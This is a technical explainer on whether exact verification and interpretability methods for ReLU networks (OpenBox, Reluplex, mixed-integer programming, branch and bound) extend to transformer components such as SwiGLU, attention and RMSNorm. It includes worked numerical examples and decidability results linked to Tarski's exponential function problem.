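# Do exact interpretability and verification methods survive the move away from ReLU?

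## Activation functions, transformers and the meanings of "exact"

Exact methods establish facts about a trained neural network with the certainty of a proof, whereas ordinary testing only samples its behaviour. Verification methods prove or refute that a network's output has some property for every input in a stated set. Exact interpretability methods describe a network's computation without approximation error, for instance by writing out the formula that holds on part of its input space. Researchers built many of these methods for networks whose only nonlinear component was ReLU, a function made of two straight pieces. Large language models mostly use curved functions, products, exponentials and divisions instead. Whether a given method still works on them depends on which of these operations it has to handle and on what "exact" means for that method.

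### Layers and activation functions

A neural network is a chain of layers. A basic layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to each entry, giving σ(Wx + b). Training sets the weights and biases, while the designer picks σ. The part Wx + b is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. A chain of affine maps is itself affine, so without activation functions a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can. For example, a neuron (one entry of a layer's output) with weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.5 takes the input (1, 2), computes 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1, and outputs σ(−1).

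The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function max(0, z), which turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves other inputs unchanged. A network built from affine maps and ReLU is a piecewise-linear network, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the output is an affine function of the input on each region.

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since Φ(−1) is about 0.159, GELU(−1) is −0.159, and GELU(1) is 0.841. SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is z/(1 + e^(−z)); its values at −1 and 1 are −0.269 and 0.731. Far from zero, both curves are close to ReLU. At z = 5, GELU differs from 5 by about a millionth and SiLU is 4.97. But neither curve is straight on any interval, so exact methods that rely on straight pieces can't be applied to them.

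Most large models now use a gated layer, which applies two linear maps to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry, usually after passing one of them through an activation function. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, write this family of layers as (Px) ⊙ φ(Wx), where x is the input, P and W are weight matrices, φ is the activation function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The layer is called SwiGLU when φ is SiLU and ReGLU when φ is ReLU. In a full feed-forward layer, another matrix maps the product back to the model's ordinary width.

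Suppose that at one SwiGLU neuron, the linear projection that goes through SiLU is 1 and the other is −2. The output is 0.731 × (−2) = −1.46. Doubling the input changes the projections to 2 and −4, but the output becomes −7.05, nearly five times as large. Replacing SiLU with ReLU, which gives ReGLU, doesn't make the output proportional to the input either. On the same numbers, ReGLU's output goes from −2 to −8, because it is a quadratic function of the input wherever the gate is active.

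### Attention and normalization

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Its blocks alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer of the kind just described, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector.

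In attention, three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights by dividing e^s for each token's score s by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens the query can attend to. The output is the weighted average of the values. For example, if d is 4 and a query has dot products 2 and 0 with two keys, the scores are 1 and 0, and the weights are e/(e + 1) = 0.731 and 0.269. If the two values are 10 and 20, the output is 12.69. This calculation involves a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, then an exponential, a division and another product.

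The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a variant of softmax that adds a learned term e^(z′) to the denominator, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. With z′ = 0, the weights in the example drop to 0.576 and 0.212.

Normalization layers rescale each token's vector by its own size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation: γ ⊙ (x − μ)/√(s² + ε) + β, where s² is the variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and variance 1, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 it becomes (−1, 1). RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, and divides by the root of the average square: γ ⊙ x/√(average of x² + ε). For (1, 3) the average square is 5 and its root is 2.236, so the result is (0.447, 1.342). The vector (2, 6) gives the same result, up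 to the effect of ε. An affine map whose output stays the same whenever its input is doubled must be constant, so normalization takes a network out of the piecewise-linear class, whatever its activation function.

### What current models use

Developers' reports leave little doubt about which activation functions open-weight models use. Early transformers used ReLU or GELU in their feed-forward layers. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad convergence since then on gated layers, especially SwiGLU. DeepSeek-R1, for example, combines SwiGLU with RMSNorm (*Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, 2026). Lyu and colleagues offer a reason for the popularity of gating. They prove that, in a two-layer network with random inputs, gating improves the conditioning of the matrix that governs training speed. Gated models learned faster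 in their experiments, but the gap between training and test performance stayed about the same.

Some developers have since modified SwiGLU to keep its products from growing too large. DeepSeek-V4 clamps the ungated reading to the range from −10 to 10 and caps the gate at 10. These limits add a few corners to a smooth function, but they also keep each product from exceeding 100 in size, a bound that a verifier could use without any computation. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, still used SwiGLU in its Kimi K2.6 model of April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026). Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists an activation called SiTU-GLU for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July. SiTU-GLU is still a smooth function and a product, but it passes both readings through a scaled tanh,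 an S-shaped curve. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes it as almost identical to SwiGLU near zero and level at 100 for large positive inputs.

The clearest return to a ReLU-type activation is in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports squared ReLU, max(0, z)², in the feed-forward layers of a 31.6-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues appear to count the Nemotron 3 family among SwiGLU models, but NVIDIA's own report is the better authority. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales the same architecture to 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scales it to 550 billion. *Training nGPT* (2026), which uses the Nemotron 3 design in its experiments, also lists squared ReLU as part of that design.

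Squared ReLU maps −1 to 0 and 3 to 9. As with ReLU, a neuron that is off contributes exactly zero, which exact methods exploit. *BitSparse* (2026) found that an average of 92.7% of activations were zero in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, an earlier NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters. But a neuron that is on squares its input, so the output of ten such layers can be a polynomial of degree 1,024 on each region, even without attention and normalization. The Nemotron 3 models also use RMSNorm and some attention layers, so they are not piecewise linear, and no ReLU method applies to them unchanged.

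DeepSeek-V4 still uses plain ReLU in a small "indexer" that runs before the main attention step. The indexer scores compressed blocks of earlier text with a weighted sum of ReLUs and keeps only the highest-scoring blocks. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared in November 2026, has a similar selector in 24 of its 93 layers, which picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Hard selection creates a separate difficulty for exact methods because the output can jump when one block displaces another.

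Hardware costs are creating some pressure towards simpler functions, for reasons unrelated to verification. DeepSeek-V4's developers propose replacing SwiGLU with an activation that needs no exponentials or divisions, and both ReLU and its square fit that description. Changing the activation may not hurt performance much. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained pairs of small language models that differed only in the gate, one with SiLU and one with a curve that rises to a peak and falls back to zero. The final losses differed by about 0.1%. When they cut off the positive side of the gate in models already trained with SwiGLU, the loss rose sharply, by 0.40 at 9 million parameters and 0.96 at 30 million. The models are tiny, so this only suggests that developers can change the gate before training with little effect on performance, but not afterwards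 without a sharp rise in loss.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers of closed models rarely disclose such details about their flagship systems. Outsiders can guess that those systems resemble the open ones, but a proof requires the actual activation function and weights.

### Verification queries, soundness and completeness

A verification query is the question of whether a stated property of a network's output holds for every input in a stated set. For example, take the one-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, the set of all x from −1 to 1, and the property f(x) ≤ 0.6. Testing a thousand values of x would reveal no violation, but it would leave infinitely many values unchecked.

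A quick way to cover all of them is to bound each term separately. On this set ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so f(x) is at most 1.5. That bound is correct but too loose to settle the query, so a verifier with only this technique would return "unknown". Splitting the set at zero gives a tighter bound. The network is 0.5x for x ≥ 0 and −0.5x for x < 0, and neither exceeds 0.5 on this set, so the property holds. If the query were f(x) ≤ 0.4 instead, x = 1 would refute it.

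A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "disproved" rather than "unknown". Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete. The bounding technique above is sound but incomplete, and adding case splitting makes it complete on this network.

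The input set is harder to choose for a language model. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^52 different prompts of ten tokens, far too many to check one at a time. Verifiers often use a continuous set instead, such as all vectors within a small distance of the ones that represent a given prompt. Most points in such a set do not correspond to any text. A proof over the whole set covers the original prompt, but it covers another wording only if the vectors for that wording are also in the set.

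### Four senses of "exact"

Authors attach the word "exact" to at least four different achievements, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

**A complete answer to a query** is a yes or no, like the one case splitting gave for the toy network. It settles one question and need not reveal anything about how the network works. The definition does not require straight pieces, so it does not exclude networks with curved activations, although case splitting may no longer work for them.

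**A description can be exact on a region.** For every x ≥ 0, the toy network equals 0.5x. Someone who knows this formula can answer any question about the network on that region, including questions nobody posed in advance. If the formula must be affine, this sense of "exact" depends on linear pieces, which GELU lacks because it doesn't match a straight line on any interval.

**A description exact at one input.** GELU(1) is 0.841, so the linear map "multiply by 0.841" reproduces GELU's output exactly at z = 1. At z = 2 the map gives 1.68, but the true value is 1.95. The tangent line at z = 1 is also exact there, but its slope is 1.08. Two descriptions can therefore both be exact at an input and still give different values for how strongly the output responds to it. Almost any function can be matched exactly at a single point, so such a match guarantees little.

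**An exact algebraic rewriting of the weights** changes a network's parameters but leaves its output the same for every input. For example, when a weight matrix directly follows RMSNorm, one can multiply the learned scale γ into the matrix and drop it from the normalization layer. With weights (3, 5) and γ = (2, 1), the merged weights are (6, 5), and both versions turn the normalized vector (1, 1) into 11. The identity holds in real-number arithmetic whatever activation function comes next. Such a rewriting can make a model easier to read, but it doesn't by itself prove any bound on the model's output.

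The components a method has to handle in a given model largely determine which of these senses of "exact" it can achieve. In the table, "smooth" means having no corners or jumps.

| Component | Piecewise linear | Smooth | Product or quotient of input-dependent quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Yes | No, corner at zero | No |
| GELU | No | Yes | No, one curve in one variable |
| SwiGLU | No | Yes, unless clamped | Product of two readings |
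| Softmax attention | No | Yes | Both: queries times keys, a ratio of exponentials, weights times values |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | No | Yes, with ε above zero | Quotient: a vector divided by its own size |

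## How linear pieces give ReLU networks exact answers

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed combination of these states, a ReLU network is a chain of affine maps and is therefore affine itself. The inputs that produce a given combination form a polytope, a region with flat faces. These polytopes are the network's linear regions.

Two families of exact methods depend on this fact. Exact decomposition computes the affine formula for a region and the inequalities that define the region. Complete verification searches combinations of states until it proves or refutes a property.

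Both work on a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between 0 and 1.

The network has a sum neuron, which receives x₁ + x₂, and a difference neuron, which receives x₁ − x₂. At the input (1, 0.5) they receive 1.5 and 0.5, so both are on. Replacing each ReLU with its input gives f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is 1 at this point. The formula holds wherever both neurons are on. The sum neuron is on throughout the box, so that region is the part of the box where x₂ is less than x₁. In the rest of the box the difference neuron is off, and f = x₁ + x₂.

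### Writing out the formula for a region

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this calculation into a general method called OpenBox. Suppose z is the list of inputs to one layer's neurons. On each of its straight pieces, the activation function multiplies a neuron's input by a slope r and adds an intercept t. For ReLU, r is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and t is always 0. The next layer, with weights W and biases b, therefore receives

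W(r ⊙ z + t) + b = W̃z + b̃,

where W̃ is W with each column multiplied by the slope of the neuron that feeds it, and b̃ = Wt + b. Both are constant as long as no neuron changes state. Repeating the substitution layer by layer gives a single matrix Ŵ and a single vector b̂, and the network's output is Ŵx + b̂ on the whole region. In the example, the sum neuron has weights (1, 1) and the difference neuron (1, −1), and the output adds the former and subtracts the latter. The result is Ŵ = (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which is the formula 2x₂ again.

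The same substitution gives the region's boundaries. While the states stay fixed, the input to every neuron is an affine function of x. Keeping that input within one straight piece of the activation function takes at most two linear inequalities (one for ReLU), so a network with N hidden neurons needs at most 2N. The region is therefore defined by finitely many linear inequalities, which makes it a polytope and completes the proof.

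The networks that Chu and colleagues studied end in a softmax, which isn't piecewise linear. This matters little because softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the boundary between two classes is still flat within each region. The affine formula describes the scores, and the final softmax turns them into probabilities. This reasoning doesn't extend to the softmax in attention, because later layers compute with its output.

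Since the formula is exact on a region, all inputs there share one explanation. Chu and colleagues compared their method, OpenBox, with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input. They used 600 test images from each of two tasks, telling ankle boots from bags and telling coats from pullovers. OpenBox reproduced every predicted probability. LIME's fitted models missed many of them, did especially badly on coats and pullovers, and sometimes gave "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Blanking out the pixels with the largest weights changed the networks' predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME.

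The explanation is guaranteed to be constant only within a region. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave identical weights to an image and its nearest neighbour in the sample. Many of the other pairs presumably lay on opposite sides of a boundary, where the weights can jump even though the output does not. The inequalities give the distance to the nearest boundary. At (1, 0.5) the difference neuron receives 0.5, and changing each coordinate by at most δ lowers this by at most 2δ. So f = 2x₂ for every input that differs from that point by at most 0.25 in each coordinate.

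An exact formula can still be hard to read. On images of coats and pullovers, the weights of an ordinary network were cluttered. Chu and colleagues then trained a second network with non-negative and sparse weights, which were easier to interpret, and it was almost as accurate. But 7,874 of the 8,000 training images fell in a single region of that network, so it was close to being one linear classifier. A network that divides its data among thousands of regions would need thousands of formulas, each with a weight for every pixel.

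### How many regions a network has

A network with N neurons has at most 2^N combinations of neuron states. OpenBox avoids listing them all by computing a combination's formula only when an input reaches that combination. A network with two inputs and 22 hidden neurons has up to about 4.2 million combinations, but 20,000 training points reached only 266. The ordinary boots-and-bags network, with 10 hidden neurons, has up to 1,024, and its training images reached 78.

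These counts cover only visited regions, and the totals are larger. The boots-and-bags network has 784 inputs and eight neurons in its first hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off across a flat surface, and eight such surfaces in general position cut a 784-dimensional space into 2^8 = 256 parts. So the network almost certainly has at least 256 regions, most of which no training image reached, and the formulas already collected do not apply in those unvisited regions.

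Depth can make regions extremely small. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so it has two straight pieces on this interval. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives four pieces, and a chain of 20 copies, which needs only 40 neurons, gives 2^20, or about a million. The pieces are equally wide, so an exact formula for one of them covers less than a millionth of the inputs between 0 and 1.

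Trained networks are usually far from this extreme. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that with random weights, and under mild conditions, the average number of regions per unit of volume does not grow exponentially with depth. For n neurons and d inputs, the total is roughly n^d/d! when n is much larger than d. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices of input space. The count started near n²/2, the formula's value for d = 2, and changed little during training. Even training on random labels, which should favor networks with more regions, did not produce an exponential increase.

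This result is most useful when there are few inputs, because the number of inputs, d, is the exponent. For 1,000 neurons, the formula gives about 500,000 regions with two inputs but about 3 × 10^23 with ten. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound becomes 2^n, the same as the worst case.

Counting the regions of a particular network is hard, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in the literature that give different totals. Some are based on the neurons' states, others on the function the network computes. For example, one six-neuron network has seven regions by the first criterion, two of which have no area, but only three distinct affine formulas. Under all six definitions, exact counting is #P-hard even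 with one hidden layer, so an efficient method very probably doesn't exist. With two or more hidden layers, even telling whether the network's function has more than one affine piece is NP-hard. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, instead estimated the count by sampling combinations of neuron states.

A method can still answer some questions exactly by visiting only nearby regions. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, proved that the regions fit together face to face, and that crossing a face normally changes the state of exactly one neuron. Their algorithm, GeoCert, finds the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. It starts in the image's region, repeatedly crosses the nearest face it hasn't crossed, and stops when the nearest face is one where the classification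 changes.

On a network with 70 hidden neurons, GeoCert took an average of 1.3 seconds per image to find the exact distance, measured by the largest change to any pixel, while a mixed-integer solver took 0.9 seconds. On another network, with 40 hidden neurons, GeoCert took 4.0 seconds and the solver took 0.7. GeoCert was slower on both, but it proves a steadily rising lower bound on the distance as it runs. In a test with a five-minute limit, which was too short for either method to finish, GeoCert proved a larger lower bound than the solver in every case.

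### Turning a query into constraints

Most complete verifiers describe a possible counterexample with a set of constraints and use a solver to check whether anything satisfies them, rather than going from region to region. For example, to check whether f > −0.1 everywhere in the example's box, the solver looks for a point in the box with f ≤ −0.1. It needs variables for x₁, x₂ and f, plus an input z and an output y for each neuron. All the constraints are linear except y = max(0, z).

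A solver can split this last constraint into two cases: either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. With n neurons, it then has to examine 2^n linear problems in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that postpones most of these choices. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical case analysis with a procedure for arithmetic. That procedure extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities.

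Reluplex at first lets a neuron's y differ from max(0, z). It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs the neurons where y and max(0, z) differ, one at a time. A repair can violate a linear constraint, and simplex then has to fix the violation. If the same neuron keeps needing repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off. Katz and colleagues set the threshold for splitting at five repairs in their tests.

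In the example, Reluplex can work out from the input box that the sum neuron receives between 0.5 and 2.5, so it is always on. The difference neuron receives between −0.5 and 1.5, so it could be on or off. Simplex might begin at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, with z = 0.5 and y = 0.6 for the difference neuron. Then f is −0.1, which is negative as a counterexample requires, but the ReLU requires y to be 0.5. Lowering y to 0.5 raises f to 0. Increasing x₁ to raise z to 0.6 also raises the sum neuron's output by 0.1, so f is again 0. After enough failed repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If the difference neuron is on, f is 2x₂, which cannot be negative. If it is off, f is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

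Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved another property, about distant, slower aircraft, for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four, after 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing. It also found a counterexample to a property of one network, confirming an inconsistency that simulations had already revealed.

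Three hundred neurons allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations of states, so Reluplex must have examined only a tiny fraction of them. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds often fixed the states of the rest. The program used rounded arithmetic, so its results were not proofs in the strictest sense. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, still encodes each ReLU with the same pair of variables.

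Mixed-integer programming is the main alternative. A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is stably on and y = z. If u ≤ 0 it is stably off and y = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l below zero and u above it, needs a binary variable a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and four inequalities:

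y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

For the difference neuron, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. Setting a = 0 turns the third inequality into y ≤ 0 and forces y = 0. The encoding therefore reproduces ReLU exactly. The sum neuron is stable and doesn't need a binary variable, so the problem has only one binary variable.

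Early comparisons of the two approaches seemed to conflict. Katz and colleagues gave several solvers four hours for each of eight simple queries. Reluplex answered all eight, but Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, answered only the three that required no case splitting. Tjeng and colleagues later reported that their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a classifier.

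Much of the difference came from computing tight bounds before the search. Tight bounds make more neurons stable, and a stable ReLU is exactly linear, so the verifier doesn't need to search over it. In one test, the verifier checked whether small changes to images of digits could alter their classification. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all valid images instead of only those near the image being tested, the average number of cases per query rose from about 2 to 650, and the average time from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

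### Relaxing and splitting

A solver rarely tries all values of the binary variables. It usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, so that a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, provides a bound. As Tjeng and colleagues note, this gives a relaxation that Ruediger Ehlers had used in a verifier called Planet. Eliminating a from the four inequalities leaves

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

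On a graph of y against z, these lines enclose a triangle, so this is commonly called the "triangle relaxation". The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. For the difference neuron, its corners are (−0.5, 0), (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), and the upper bound is y ≤ 0.75z + 0.375.

Substituting this upper edge into f gives

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.375 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.375.

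The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, where it equals −0.25, so f is at least −0.25 throughout the box. This triangle bound is much tighter than the bound f ≥ 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 that comes from treating the two neurons' outputs as unrelated intervals, but it doesn't prove that f > −0.1. At the point where the triangle bound is lowest, the linear program sets a to 0.5, as if the neuron were half on. This allows an output of 0.75, although the real neuron outputs 0.5.

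Branch and bound removes this error by splitting the problem into subproblems. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a search for the network's minimum output. For each subproblem, the algorithm computes a lower bound from a relaxation and an upper bound by running the network on some input. If the lower bound is high enough to prove the property, the algorithm discards the subproblem. If the input violates the property, the search ends with a counterexample. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the subproblem and bounds the parts. Reluplex and Planet are both special cases, with different relaxations and different rules for choosing where to split. Reluplex's relaxation replaces the triangle's sloping upper edge with the flat line y ≤ u, which gives a bound of −1 on the example.

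In the example, the algorithm splits on the difference neuron at zero. In the "on" case, x₁ ≥ x₂ and the neuron's output is exactly y = z, so f = 2x₂ and its minimum is 0. In the "off" case, x₂ ≥ x₁ and y = 0, so f = x₁ + x₂ and its minimum is 1, at (0.5, 0.5). The true minimum over the box is therefore 0, which proves that f > −0.1. Neither case needs the triangle, because ReLU is a single straight line on each side of zero.

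Networks with many neurons work the same way. Each split makes one more neuron exactly linear, and once all the unstable neurons have a fixed state, the linear program gives the exact minimum for that case. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k such cases, so the search always ends and the verifier is complete, at least with exact arithmetic.

The algorithm can also split the range of an input, with less predictable results. If it halves the range of x₂, the triangle relaxation gives lower bounds of 0 and 0.67 for the two halves, which settles the query. If it halves the range of x₁ instead, the half from 0.5 to 1 still has a lower bound of −0.17. Halving that range again raises the bound to exactly −0.1, which is still slightly too low for a proof. Further splits of x₁ bring the bound closer to 0, but no finite number of them raises it to 0.

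Bunel and colleagues therefore used quick estimates to find the most useful split. One of their rules computes a rough bound for each half of every input's range and picks the input whose worse half has the higher bound. In the example, the rule would pick x₂. Splitting inputs worked well for networks with few inputs, but splitting neurons chosen by a similar estimate worked better for convolutional networks with many inputs. In some cases the new methods were almost 100 times faster than earlier ones.

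### Why the problem is still NP-complete

No known complete verifier is fast on every network, and probably none can be, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. When a counterexample exists, there is a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. But a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, so most computer scientists think none exists.

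Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof that Katz and colleagues gave in their Reluplex paper. The original proof used an input that violates the property as its certificate, but it did not rule out inputs with so many digits that checking them would take too long. Sälzer and Lange use the neurons' states as the certificate instead. Fixing these states turns the query into a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The argument works for every piecewise-linear activation function. It also shows that the entire query takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of such neurons.

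The other half of the proof translates a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a query about a ReLU network. A 3SAT formula joins clauses with "and", where each clause joins three true-or-false statements (or their negations) with "or". The question is whether any assignment makes the whole formula true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the translation needs only simple parts:

- 1 − x computes "not x".
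- 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes "or": it is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and otherwise 1.
- Adding the results for m clauses gives m only if every clause is true.

But a network's inputs can be any real numbers, so the query must also restrict each input to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had added neurons for this purpose, but an input of 0.5 could pass their test. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The query then requires all these test outputs to be zero and the sum to equal m, which some input can satisfy exactly when the formula has a solution. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

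These results are for the worst case, and real queries can be much easier, as the drone networks show. When the input set is small, most neurons may be stable, and only the rest make the query difficult. Refuting a property is easier to document than proving it, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while a proof has to cover every branch of the search, and there may be exponentially many.

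### Which steps need straight pieces

Both families of methods combine steps that work only for straight pieces with steps that do not depend on the activation function's shape.

| Step | Needs straight pieces? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give each neuron one slope and intercept for a whole region | Yes | A curve's slope changes from point to point |
| Describe a region with linear inequalities | Yes | Inputs to deeper neurons must be affine functions of x |
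| Treat a stable neuron as exactly linear | Yes | A curve is still curved on one side of zero |
| Encode a neuron exactly with a binary variable and linear constraints | Yes | The variable chooses between two straight lines |
| Remove a neuron's relaxation error with one split | Yes | Each side of the split must be a single line |
| Settle every case after finitely many splits | Yes | Each final case must be an exact linear program |
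| Use the neurons' states as a certificate | Yes | Fixing them must leave only linear constraints |
| Carry intervals from layer to layer | No | This needs only the function's range on an interval |
| Enclose an activation function between lines | No | Lines can enclose a curve too |
| Split a query, bound the parts and discard those already proved | No | Any sound bound will do |
| Refute a property with a counterexample | No | This only requires running the network |

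## What can be decided in principle, and what holds on real hardware

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, but a search over which neurons are active always ends with an answer. If the activation function isn't piecewise linear, that search may never end. Whether another algorithm could always give an answer depends on the activation function, and for several common ones this is an open problem in mathematical logic.

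Squared ReLU is one of the easier cases. A query about a feed-forward network with squared ReLU can be written as a finite collection of polynomial equations and inequalities, and Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such statement about the real numbers. RMSNorm adds only a division and a square root, which polynomials can also express (y = √v means that y² = v and y ≥ 0). Verification may take more computation than for ReLU. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) restates a theorem of Wurm's that covers any activation function that matches a nonlinear polynomial on some interval, as squared ReLU does. If the network can also pass values through unchanged, verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and possibly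 harder.

### Exponentials and Tarski's open problem

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), tanh and SiLU all contain an exponential. In the 1950s Tarski asked whether an algorithm could still decide every statement about the real numbers if e^x were allowed alongside addition, multiplication and comparison. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is a sound and complete verifier for networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. NLReLU is a little-used activation function defined as ln(1 + max(0, x)).

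One direction of the proof simply translates the network into equations. A neuron that computes y = σ(x) becomes (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, the other activations have similar equations, and the rest of the network is linear. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore answer every verification query about such a network.

The converse is harder, because a query has to express multiplication and exponentials using only weighted sums and the network's activations. The identity e^x = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) looks like a shortcut, but it divides one quantity that depends on the input by another, which ordinary layers cannot do. Isac and colleagues construct the logarithm instead. For x between 0 and 1,

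ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x).

At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to ln 0.5 = −0.693. The query uses numbers a and b such that σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x, so it doesn't have to compute the inverse functions. Logarithms then provide products of positive numbers, since ln(pq) = ln p + ln q, and exponentials, since y = e^x means x = ln y. Isac and colleagues finish the proof with a theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie, which reduces Tarski's problem to statements of the form "there are numbers such that...", in which the only exponential is e^(1/(1 + x²)).

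The last term of the identity, ln(1 + x), comes from NLReLU, so the theorem doesn't cover networks with only sigmoid and tanh. Isac and colleagues left removing NLReLU to future work.

SiLU and SwiGLU consist of arithmetic and exponentials too, and *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) lists SwiGLU among the functions that Tarski's language can define. An algorithm for his problem would therefore decide queries about these networks as well. For SwiGLU, the converse has a short proof that does not need NLReLU. It uses two identities:

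x = SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x), and e^x = −SiLU(x)/SiLU(−x) for x ≠ 0.

SiLU satisfies SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x and, for x ≠ 0, −SiLU(x)/SiLU(−x) = e^x. At x = 1, SiLU(x) is about 0.731 and SiLU(−x) is about −0.269, so the difference is 1 and the negated ratio is about 2.718. Multiplying the first identity by another input p gives px = p·SiLU(x) − p·SiLU(−x). The right side is the difference of two SwiGLU neurons, so a SwiGLU layer can multiply any two of its inputs exactly. By the second identity, when x ≠ 0, y = e^x holds exactly when y·SiLU(−x) + SiLU(x) = 0, and the left side also combines two SwiGLU neurons. With the Macintyre–Wilkie theorem, this makes verification of SwiGLU networks equivalent to Tarski's problem if inputs can be any real numbers. The argument fails for plain SiLU because an ungated layer can't multiply two of its inputs in this way.

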